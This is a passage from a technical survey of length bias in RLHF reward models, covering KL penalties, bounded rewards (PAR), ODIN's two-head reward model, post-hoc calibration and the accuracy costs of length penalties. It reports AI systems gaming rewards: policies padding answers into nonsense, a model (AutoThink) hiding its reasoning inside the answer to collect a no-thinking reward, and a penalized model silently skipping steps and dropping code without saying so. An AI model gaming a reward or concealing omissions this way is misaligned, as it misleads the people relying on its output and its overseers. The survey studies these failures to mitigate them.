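Since each setting is a crude tool, one might hope to find a good combination. *ODIN* reports the most thorough attempt, judged by win score at each answer length. The PPO search covered four values of β from 0.0025 to 0.02, PPO clipping ranges ε of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and reward clipping at 2, at 4 or not at all. It also varied the learning rate and the number of answers sampled between rounds of updates. The full grid has 324 combinations, and each run took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs. (The researchers did not finish all the runs at the lowest β.)

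A larger β prevented excessive growth in length, but the win score fell as the policy moved closer to the SFT model. With reward clipping, β made little difference when responses were close to the SFT model's length, perhaps because clipping had already removed much of the reward that the KL penalty was counteracting.

The effect of ε also depended on reward clipping. Without reward clipping, a smaller ε raised the front by around 2.5 points. With it, 0.1 and 0.4 both did better than the usual 0.2. Some reward-clipping thresholds did better than no clipping near the SFT model's length, but with ReMax a threshold of 1 hindered learning because it hid the difference between good answers and better ones. Answers got longer when more were sampled before updating, even though this should have made hacking harder by drawing more of the training data from an older policy.

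The researchers found no simple rule for choosing these settings together. Tuning them raised the Pareto front, but a developer would have to repeat the search for each new reward model, so the researchers decided to change the reward model itself.

### PAR and the case for bounded rewards

Fu and colleagues proposed that the reward should have an upper and lower bound, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. They tested these design principles mainly on Gemma2-2B, using PPO and the UltraFeedback preference dataset.

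To test the first principle, they capped raw scores at 5 in one run and raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 in another. Both changes lowered the reward model's score and raised the win rate. To test the second, they compared several S-shaped curves. Curves centred on a reference score did better than uncentred ones. With a curve shifted to the right, learning was slow at first and reward hacking followed. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

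The table shows length-controlled win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval, judged by DeepSeek-V3. Minmax rescales scores to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest scores so far. Clipping here keeps scores within one standard deviation of the running mean. The length column gives response length at the end of training, probably in characters, AlpacaEval's usual unit.

| | Best checkpoint | After one epoch | Average length |
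|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 899 |
| PPO on raw scores | 70.5% | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipping | 70.6% | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Scaling | 69.9% | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid | 72.2% | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Minmax | 69.0% | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 69.4% | 70.8% | 1,207 |

With PAR, the model stays good for longer during training, so developers don't have to stop at exactly the right moment. In a two-epoch test, PAR kept its win rate while Minmax deteriorated. But PAR did not produce a better model. At their best checkpoints, all the methods were within about 3 points of one another, which Fu and colleagues list as a limitation.

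The lengths in the table show that PAR prevented a breakdown, but they don't show that it curbs ordinary wordiness, because answers from the collapsed policies were often nonsense as well as long. For example, when asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, the policy trained on raw scores wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads".

The PPO runs also had a length penalty. The paper's pseudocode subtracts 0.01 from the score for each token beyond 300, before any other transformation. In English, 300 tokens is roughly 1,200 characters, which is almost exactly the final length of PAR's answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists PAR under length reward shaping, but these runs can't show how much of the length control came from the sigmoid rather than the penalty.

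The order of the length penalty and the sigmoid also matters. If an answer scores 5 points above the reference and the penalty for running 100 tokens over the threshold is 1 point, subtracting the penalty before the sigmoid lowers the final reward by only about 0.01. Subtracting it after the sigmoid lowers the reward by the full point.

### Do high rewards harm the critic?

Fu and colleagues argue that very high rewards damage training through their effect on the critic. Larger rewards make returns vary more, so the critic's squared errors grow and it has more difficulty learning to predict returns. The advantages then become erratic, and the policy takes steps that are too large.

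Some of the paper's evidence fits this explanation. The critic's loss was steadier with PAR than with raw scores. On the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset, PAR beat raw scores with PPO and A2C, which both use a critic. It helped less with GRPO, which doesn't use one. In an earlier GRPO test on UltraFeedback, raw scores caused no reward hacking.

The theory is less convincing. The paper's theorem bounds the variance of the return by 1/(1 − γ)², but its PPO settings include γ = 1, where the bound is infinite. A simpler argument would be enough, since if we ignore KL penalties, a final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4.

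Scaling also keeps the variance of the reward small, at about 1, but the policy still collapsed, so small returns are evidently not enough to prevent collapse. Some of the benefit of bounded rewards may instead come from a KL penalty that is heavier relative to the reward. If scores range over 20 points, Minmax divides every score difference by 20, which is equivalent to multiplying β by 20. Scaling divides by the standard deviation, which is usually much smaller than the full range, so the relative penalty is lighter than under Minmax. Training on raw scores with β raised to match Minmax would test this explanation.

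Fu and colleagues' most useful finding may be that the reward model becomes unreliable at high scores. Its estimate of the probability that a response beats the reference agreed well with the win rate judged by DeepSeek-V3 up to about 80%, which corresponds to a reward 1.4 points above the reference's. Beyond that, the estimate kept rising while the win rate fell. A policy therefore gains little real quality from higher scores in that range, regardless of their effect on the critic.

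### Replacing the KL penalty

Some developers, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, have stopped using the KL penalty for tasks that a program can check. Dropping it is riskier with a learned reward or an AI judge. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with feedback from GPT-4.1 Nano. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference answers rose from 26% to 44% without a KL penalty and to 53% with one. In a mathematics test where a small language model graded the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 56% accuracy with the penalty and fell to 2% without it.

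Staying near the SFT model limits both real and false gains. When the reward is easy to exploit, the false gains can be larger, so staying close doesn't always reduce overall quality.

Ackermann and colleagues' alternative, gradient regularization, penalizes the size of the policy's gradient instead of its distance from the SFT model. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy changes the score a lot and the reward model is more likely to be wrong. Gradient regularization reached 59% in the chat test and 68% in mathematics. The chat win rates are not corrected for length, so they don't show whether the method keeps answers short.

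## Taking length out of the reward model

Clipping, rescaling and the KL penalty don't remove the reward model's bias toward longer answers. Developers can instead try to remove it before reinforcement learning begins, so that padding an answer doesn't raise its reward. They can change the preference data, change how they train the reward model, or correct the scores of a finished reward model.

### Balancing the preference data

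Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by how much longer or shorter the preferred answer was, in 10-token steps, then discarded pairs until longer and shorter preferred answers were equally common at each length difference. If the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer in 300 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 200, they would discard 100 of the 300. After this balancing, always picking the longer answer is right only half the time.

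They also tried random pairing, which adds pairs instead of discarding them. For a given prompt, it labels the rejected answer as better than a preferred answer to a different prompt, because the second answer is off topic. Length doesn't help predict these labels. If anything, the longer answer is more often the one labeled worse, since preferred answers tend to be slightly longer.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
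|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation with length, ordinary data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with length, balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation with length, random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Win rate against standard PPO (tokens), balanced | not reported | 57% (148) | 44% (82) |
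| Win rate against standard PPO (tokens), random pairing | 49% (139) | 58% (256) | 44% (112) |

On Stack, the balanced policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and still won 57% of comparisons against standard PPO's 257-token answers. A judge's preference for length can't explain that result. But balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets, leaving it barely better than guessing on WebGPT. Some loss is unavoidable because the test pairs still favour longer answers, but balancing also discards training data.

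Random pairing reduced the correlation without losing accuracy, but it did not reliably shorten answers. On RLCD, the policy's answers were longer than standard PPO's 94 tokens.

### Counterfactual pairs

Even in a balanced dataset, a longer answer usually differs from a shorter one in content too. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, therefore built counterfactual pairs, in which only the length or only the content changes. They took 50,000 pairs whose preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 variants. For a preferred answer A and a shorter rejected answer B, the method works as follows:

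1. Rewrite A to about B's length without changing its meaning, for example by cutting repetition. Call the result A′. Other variants stretch B with filler.
2. Score the variants with a reward model. If it preferred A to B but prefers B to A′, its preference has flipped. A pair counts as length-biased if more than half of these tests flip.
3. For each biased pair, train the new reward model to prefer B to A′.
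4. Also train it to prefer A to A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content, such as missing details.

By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased. The weak point is step 3, which overrides the original label because a reward model's preference changed. If A was better because it covered more, shortening it to B's length may remove what made it better. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that the meaning stayed the same, but the judgment still came from a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

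The retrained reward models no longer favored longer answers, but they were otherwise poor at telling good answers from bad. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. On the first version of RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs where guessing scores 50%, the best retrained model scored 50.6%.

The policies improved far more than one would expect from those scores. After PPO, the best one had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Its answers were a little over half as long. Shorter answers can't fully explain the improvement, because a policy trained with a reimplementation of ODIN's reward model wrote answers of similar length and had a win rate of only 12.2%. The reward model may have learned something from the pairs with degraded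 content that RewardBench doesn't measure.

### ODIN's two heads

*ODIN* leaves the data alone and gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, on the same network. One is meant to score quality, Q, and the other to absorb the effect of length, H. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to their sum:

ranking loss = −log σ( [Q(chosen) + H(chosen)] − [Q(rejected) + H(rejected)] ).

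By itself this would let the heads divide the work in any way. A further loss pushes everything related to length into H:

length loss = |corr(Q, length)| − corr(H, length).

Its minimum is −1, reached when Q is uncorrelated with length and H is perfectly correlated with it. A third term, the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weights, pushes the heads to use different features of the network. Setting Q's weights to zero would satisfy both extra terms, so training holds the size of the weights fixed. When reinforcement learning begins, developers discard H and use Q as the reward.

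On the OpenAssistant test pairs, Q's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. The researchers then trained policies with PPO and ReMax. At 210 tokens and above, the best ODIN policies scored higher at a given length than the best policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even when those also used reward clipping and a tuned length penalty. Human raters also preferred ODIN's policies to the length-penalty policies at all three lengths tested, by a wider margin when answers were longer. Scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks hardly changed.

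### What a correlation of zero can hide

ODIN's quality head still favoured longer answers when comparing two answers to the same prompt. It matched people's preference on 82.4% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer and 45.4% of those where they chose the shorter one. It therefore picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with about 78% for the ordinary reward model and 66% for people.

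This is possible because the length loss pools answers to different prompts, as in this invented example:

| | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question, short answer | 50 | 2.0 |
| Factual question, long answer | 150 | 2.6 |
| Essay request, short answer | 350 | 1.8 |
| Essay request, long answer | 450 | 2.4 |

Across the four answers, the correlation between score and length is 0, even though the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.6 higher. A reward model can reach zero correlation by scoring every answer to the essay request lower, but shifting all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the ranking loss or the best policy. The correlation within each prompt therefore better predicts what PPO will learn.

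### Subtracting the average reward at each length

A reward model that has already been trained can also be corrected from its scores alone. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

RM(x, y) = true reward(x, y) + b(length of y).

The method estimates b, the effect of length on the score, by local regression. To find the expected score at 200 tokens, it fits a straight line to the scored answers nearest that length, giving closer ones more weight, and takes the line's value at 200. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Doing this at every length produces a curve, and the corrected reward is the original score minus the curve's value at the answer's length.

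The correction can be calculated by hand for five invented answers if each fit uses only the three nearest answers, weighted equally. For B, C and D, the fitted value is the average of the answer's reward and those of its two neighbours. For A, the line fitted to A, B and C gives 1.3 at 100 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Score | Fitted from length | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
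| B | 200 | 2.4 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| C | 300 | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| D | 400 | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 |
| E | 500 | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

The original order is E, D, B, C, A, and the corrected order is B, D, E, A, C. E had the highest score, but it was slightly lower than its length predicts, while B scored well for a 200-token answer.

The real method uses thousands of answers and handles 300,000 in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character. Huang and colleagues also used two of the reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained Llama and Gemma policies on those pairs with DPO. Length-controlled win rates were 7 to 10 points higher with the corrected scores than with the original ones, and 1 to 4 points higher than with the fixed penalty.

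A later test by Lamparth and colleagues was less favourable. They applied the same correction to five reward models and used each to pick the best of many answers. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation with length fell from 0.32 to 0.04, which the method nearly guarantees. Within single prompts, however, the four newest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five corrected models tended to score longer answers higher. Length-controlled win rates rose in two cases and fell in two.

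The two sets of results are compatible. Huang and colleagues trained their policies with reward models that had a strong length bias, so a rough correction removed more error than it added. When the bias is already small, subtracting the same curve from the rewards for every prompt can do more harm than good.

### Fitting a curved bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also estimate the bias as a curve, but use the curve to retrain the reward model. They first train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts that model's scores from length alone. They then continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the bias changes.

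In the fitted curve, reward rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens, rose more slowly and unevenly from 100 to 200, and showed no clear pattern beyond that. A fixed penalty per token can't match this shape.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, retraining lowered the reward model's overall accuracy from 70.8% to 69.0%, but it nearly closed the accuracy gap between pairs where the longer answer was preferred and pairs where the shorter one was. Accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when the longer answer was preferred and rose from 59% to 67% when the shorter one was. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, retraining raised the length-controlled win rate from 70.3% to 72.8% and cut the average length from 170 to 146 tokens.

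### The part of length that quality explains

If longer answers really are better on average, a reward uncorrelated with length must score good long ones too low, and this objection applies to all of these methods. The calibration method explicitly assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. Zhao and colleagues concede that people may really prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

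Huang and colleagues suggest subtracting only a fraction of the curve when the assumption fails. In the five-answer example, subtracting half of it puts D first with 1.9, ahead of E with 1.7 and B with 1.5. E comes first with no correction, and B with the full correction. The preference data can't determine the right fraction, because the labels reflect both the judges' length bias and the real value of detail. A small loss of accuracy on those labels is also weak evidence of harm, because a reward model without the judges' length bias should match their labels less often.

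Another approach is to measure the effect of length while holding quality fixed. Counterfactual pairs are meant to do this. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also attempts it, using a language model to expand correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The average difference between the reward model's internal states for the long and short versions gives a direction that represents length. Subtracting each state's component along this direction, just before the final layer computes the score, removes most of the length preference without retraining.

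Their tests also show that the objection applies in practice. Several leading reward models, whose developers had curated the training data against length bias, had become biased toward short answers and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The correction reduced both this bias and the older bias toward long answers. Across five reward models, it cut the average size of the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04 and raised length-controlled win rates for four of them, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 0.8 points.

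The method is easiest to justify in mathematics, where an answer key can confirm that the long and short versions are equally correct. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues had to compute a new direction from AlpacaEval answers, with no answer key to confirm that quality stayed the same.

### Letting the prompt set the weight of length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the mistake is to treat every prompt alike. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads but doesn't discard the length head. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

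reward = Q(x, y) + p(x) × H(x, y).

The value of p can then be large for a request for a detailed explanation and near 0 for a narrow factual question. The table compares reward models trained on WebGPT and the policies PPO trained with them. The second column is calculated from the paper's error rates, assuming that people preferred the longer answer in 56% of the test pairs, as they did in the whole dataset. GPT-4o judged each policy against the one trained with the ordinary reward model.

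| Reward model | Accuracy | Picks the longer answer | Tokens after PPO | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 73% | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 48% | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 48% | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 59% | 228 | 37% | 28% |

ALBM picked the longer answer about as often as people did, while balancing and ODIN picked it less often. ALBM's policy also beat the ordinary policy while giving shorter answers, so a judge's preference for length can't explain that win. That preference could explain part of ALBM's lead over ODIN, whose answers were even shorter.

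The results are weaker evidence that prompts need different lengths. Bu and colleagues report separate scores for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" data, but they call a pair length-sensitive whenever its longer answer won, without checking whether the question called for detail. ALBM might have done better just by restoring some of the length preference on every prompt.

A more direct test used Reddit posts from four forums, on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The researchers lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM's sensitivity to length tracked the differences between forums in people's ratings more closely than ODIN's did, though four forums is a small sample. The accuracy gain was not general. In four follow-up tests with other datasets or base models, ALBM beat ODIN and balancing every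 time, but it beat the ordinary reward model only once.

The formula also has no target length. Where p is positive, a longer answer gets a higher reward as long as H keeps rising, so training with PPO still encourages padding. The ALBM policy's answers were 30 tokens longer than the SFT model's.

### Which methods trained a policy

Better scores on a reward benchmark don't guarantee a better policy, because training produces answers unlike those in the benchmark. The table shows how far each method has been tested.

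| Method | Strongest test |
|---|---|
| Balanced data, random pairing | PPO |
| Counterfactual pairs | PPO |
| ODIN | PPO and ReMax |
| ALBM | PPO |
| Post-hoc calibration | DPO on rescored answers |
| Bias fitting | DPO on relabelled pairs |
| Removing a length direction | Picking the best of 64 answers |

All of these methods have evidence beyond reward benchmarks, although 31 of the 33 calibrated reward models in that experiment were never used to train a policy. Most work on the data or architecture has included training a policy with PPO. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) did so with two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, with no reported loss in reasoning or knowledge. Its reward model still had a correlation of 0.47 with length, the lowest of the methods compared.

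The methods based on a bias curve lack this evidence, and it may matter most for them. DPO and best-of-N selection use existing answers, so the curve only has to be accurate at those answers' lengths. During PPO, the policy can move to lengths where the curve was fitted to few answers. Zhao and colleagues skipped PPO because it takes a lot of computing and is sensitive to settings. Their curve was least reliable above 200 tokens, where a policy that had learned to pad its answers would end up.

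## What shortening costs

Training a model to give shorter answers can make them worse by removing work or information that mattered. The training itself can also go wrong, in which case better training should restore the lost quality without adding length. Most evidence that helps distinguish these explanations comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

### The best length for reasoning

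Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of three small models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. On the DeepSeek model, they compared RLOO-LP, ALP and DRPO (which gives short correct answers more weight) with two baselines that had no length penalty, per-answer averaging and per-token averaging. On the Qwen3 models, they compared ALP with per-token averaging alone. They varied the strength of each penalty and used the same number of training steps for every run on a given model and task.

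In most tests, accuracy rose with average length up to a peak, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens with ALP but 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. But for Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized run. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, both Qwen3 models kept improving up to the longest answers tested. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 13.3% with the shortest answers to 21.5% with the longest.

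The researchers sampled many answers to each problem and looked at the most common one to see how answers fail at each extreme. In this invented example, three versions of a model each answer two problems 16 times. The first two columns give the number of correct answers, then the number of times the most common wrong answer appears.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Accuracy | Most common answer correct |
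|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 4, 5 | 1, 4 | 16% | 0 of 2 |
| Medium answers | 15, 1 | 4, 9 | 59% | 1 of 2 |
| Long answers | 11, 2 | 7, 3 | 56% | 2 of 2 |

When answers are too short, a model's attempts at the same problem don't converge on one result. When answers are too long, the most common result is correct on more problems, but more of the individual attempts differ from it. Nohara and colleagues found this pattern in most of their tests. Doubling the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens didn't remove the decline at long lengths, so answers being cut off can't explain it.

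The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. Longer reasoning may help someone who takes a majority vote over many attempts but hurt someone who reads a single answer.

### Accuracy lost to faulty training

Short answers can also result from bad training. In an early test without a length penalty, Nohara and colleagues made 16 updates on each batch of answers, and both length and accuracy fell. With one update per batch, length rose and accuracy stayed stable.

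Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that problems in training cause much of the accuracy loss under length penalties. They used the simplest penalty, a cut-off that gives 0 to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, and trained on 40,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers to each. They found three faults and repaired each one:

- **Uneven advantages.** Because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, a lone success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 for each success in a group where half succeed. A lower cut-off makes the rewards noisier, because it turns many answers into failures. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 3% over GRPO at similar length.
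- **Lost variety.** Clipping mostly affected rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012. Raising only the upper limit kept the model trying different approaches.
- **Groups with nothing to learn from.** Early in training, all 16 answers scored 0 on about half of the problems, mostly because they were too long. The model therefore learned mainly from problems it could already solve briefly. Later, all 16 answers were correct on nearly 40% of problems. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds of group and sampled other problems instead.

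Without the last repair, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the cut-off length. With all three repairs, length fell quickly and then rose again as the model learned to use the available space. The table shows accuracy and length for two DeepSeek-R1 models before and after this training.

| | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 84.3% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
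| AIME 2024 | 29.8% | 34.4% | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| AMC | 62.0% | 70.5% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
| Minerva | 38.4% | 43.6% | 49.8% | 53.9% |
| Olympiad | 44.1% | 48.3% | 58.2% | 60.5% |
| Average tokens | 10,499 | 2,466 | 7,747 | 2,405 |

Much of the reduction in length came from attempts that were failing anyway. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's wrong answers shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct answers shrank from 245 to 108.

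The strongest evidence for the training explanation is that accuracy recovered while the cut-off stayed the same. But the table compares each model with its own starting point, so extra training on mathematics may have raised accuracy enough to hide a loss from shorter responses. Measuring that loss would require comparing the same recipe with and without the cut-off.

The results of Nohara and colleagues suggest that some loss of accuracy remains. They also discarded groups with uniform rewards, and they made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. Their setup avoided two of the three faults, yet the strongest penalties still lowered accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found a trade-off. When they combined their recipe with more elaborate penalties, the results moved along the same accuracy-length curve instead of rising above it.

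Their recipe worked less well on Nemotron-8B, a stronger model whose original training data they didn't have. With a cut-off of 6,000 tokens, the average answer fell from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They then kept only the largest quarter of the changes to the model's weights, multiplied them by 0.7 and added them to the original model. This raised accuracy to 66.7%, and answers averaged 3,237 tokens. AIME 2024 is such a small test that both the fall and the recovery could be partly chance.

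*Think Dense, Not Long* also blames the way training combines the length penalty with the reward for correct answers.

### Pressure that never lets up

How long the pressure to shorten responses lasts also matters. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to programming problems. The judge runs its own tests over several turns, decides whether a program is correct and, if it seems faulty, tries to write an input that breaks it. Without length control, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 training steps. The share of attempts aborted during training, nearly all because they ran out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%.

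The length penalty subtracts 0.6 from an attempt's reward, but only when three conditions hold:

1. The attempt earned at least 0.9, where full marks are normally 1.
2. At least a quarter of the attempts in its group share the top reward.
3. It is longer than the upper quartile of those top-scoring attempts.

Failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems receive no extra penalty. A penalized success earns a reward of at least 0.3, while an attempt that correctly rejects a faulty program without breaking it earns at most 0.2.

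Deng and colleagues continued two runs from the same checkpoint, one with this penalty on and off in phases and one without it. The phased penalty shortened responses and prevented a late fall in average reward. In another run, they left the penalty on at every step. The judge broke 62.3% of faulty programs when its median response was 17,200 tokens, but only 59.1% after the median had fallen to 12,900. The median number of turns also dropped from 10 to 7.

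The third condition probably explains why the pressure to shorten went too far. It is relative to the length of other successful attempts, so some successes nearly always count as too long. If most successes use 10,000 to 14,000 tokens, an attempt of 13,500 may lose reward. Once most use 8,000 to 10,000, an attempt of 9,800 may lose reward. However, the drop of 3.2 percentage points comes from two stages of a single run, so other changes late in training may have contributed.

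*Shorten After You’re Right* (2026) describes a length penalty that starts only once training accuracy is improving steadily. It applies only to correct answers that are much longer than the shortest correct one. Averaged over training, responses were 40% shorter in a logic task, where performance rose by 14 points, and 33% shorter in mathematics, where performance was preserved.

Prolonged training with a length penalty did more damage to a model that recommends search queries. In the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), a fixed penalty at first led the model to answer directly with little visible reasoning. As training continued, the model lost that reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries tied to the user's input. The report warns that a short response may come from guessing a popular query without using the input.

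### How models game a length rule

A length rule only counts tokens, so the rest of the reward has to penalise omissions. If it doesn't, a shorter but worse answer can earn a higher reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) explains more generally that a simple score can't distinguish between some good and bad behaviours, and that training pushes the policy towards whichever earns the score most easily.

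In the clearest documented case, a model moved its reasoning to a part of the response where extra words didn't lower the reward. Some reasoning models can choose whether to write a thinking section before answering, and training gives them a higher reward for a correct answer without one. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined one such model, AutoThink, after its first stage of training. AutoThink often closed the thinking section immediately and then reasoned at length in the answer. On AIME 2024, its "non-thinking" responses averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for those with thinking.

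Gan and colleagues address hidden reasoning by setting a separate length limit for each problem on responses without thinking. The limit is twice the average length of the solutions that follow the thinking in responses that include it. If those solutions average 400 tokens, a response without thinking may use 800. Within the limit, a correct response without thinking earns a reward of 2 and a wrong one gets −1, while any response over the limit gets −2. With thinking, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one gets 0. After this change, hidden reasoning appeared in fewer than 10% of non-thinking responses on every benchmark, and total token use was about half that of the original models.

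Skipping steps and stopping early are also documented. For *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a 2026 write-up, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with RLOO-LP's reward and then tested it on other tasks:

- **Skipped steps.** The model had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of 2,500 tokens that contained one. Before training it checked each word and was right 94% of the time, but after training it was right 84% of the time. In half of the errors it had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. Asking it to work step by step restored the original method.
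- **Early stopping.** The model had to move one method out of a class and return the complete code. After stronger penalties, it made the change but often stopped copying the class at the point where the old method had been. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed editing, performance recovered fully.

These shortcuts are habits carried over from mathematics training. The penalty applied only there, so the shortcuts earned no reward in other tasks. In the code task, the model dropped text that it only had to copy, and its written reasoning didn't mention leaving it out. The spelling result comes from 100 attempts per model, and the reported difference is about 2.3 standard deviations.

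After training with a length penalty, all three models tested gave more blunt refusals and fewer refusals with explanations on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. The share of requests they complied with changed only slightly. This is the nearest evidence that a length penalty might make a chat model drop caveats a user needs, but no study described here shows that happening, so the risk is a conjecture.

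The same researchers also found that training with a length penalty made the reasoning easier to monitor, though one might expect the opposite. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. After the training, the reasoning more often gave the hint as a reason for the answer. Arora and Zanette had reported a decrease, but they searched for words from the hint, which also counts reasoning that mentions the hint and then claims to ignore it.

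Rules that reward longer answers have the same weakness. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models exploited rewards meant to encourage longer and more complex reasoning. The reward for reasoning actions counted at most 20 of them, so that the model wouldn't learn to write only the keywords that mark them.

### Denser sentences

A model can also save tokens by making its sentences harder to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* describes an experiment in which a length penalty led a small model to choose the shorter of two constructions. The model also began to leave out the optional "that" in phrases it hadn't seen in training. This shortening spread less reliably to unrelated grammar, appearing in only one of four constructions and only without a KL penalty.

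The same paper looks for dense writing in nine models from 2026, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. The researchers translated each sentence into Japanese and back to get a plainer version with roughly the same meaning. In general, the original sentences had more rare word combinations, more nouns used as verbs, and more inanimate subjects with verbs such as "bite". All nine models used the rare combinations and these inanimate subjects more often than human writers do.

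The researchers suspect that training on checkable tasks rewards compressed language, because a program that checks the answer doesn't test whether a person can follow it. This is a conjecture for the deployed models, since the researchers couldn't examine their training. Dense writing also isn't inevitable, as Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to reading difficulty.

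### Open-ended answers and deployed models

It is harder to tell how much shortening responses lowers their quality in ordinary chat. AI judges produced most of the chat scores for GR3 and QGLAS, and judge bias could explain the points that *How2Everything*'s model lost when its response length was controlled. Length-controlled win rates don't resolve this, because they remove part of the length effect being measured.

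In the study that tested Qwen3-4B on spelling and code, an AI judge also compared the model's replies to 100 real chat prompts with those of a model trained without the penalty. It found almost no difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information. This is mildly reassuring, but the penalty was applied only to mathematics, so the comparison didn't test training that shortens chat answers directly.

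Deployed models still give longer answers than simple requests need. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) tested 12 models on five datasets and found that their answers were often substantially longer than necessary. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, built a benchmark of prompts best answered briefly, because chatbots often add redundant explanations and hedging to such answers. Cutting length everywhere would be a mistake, though, because models asked for a text of a given length often write far too little, stop early or refuse (*LIFEBENCH*, 2025).

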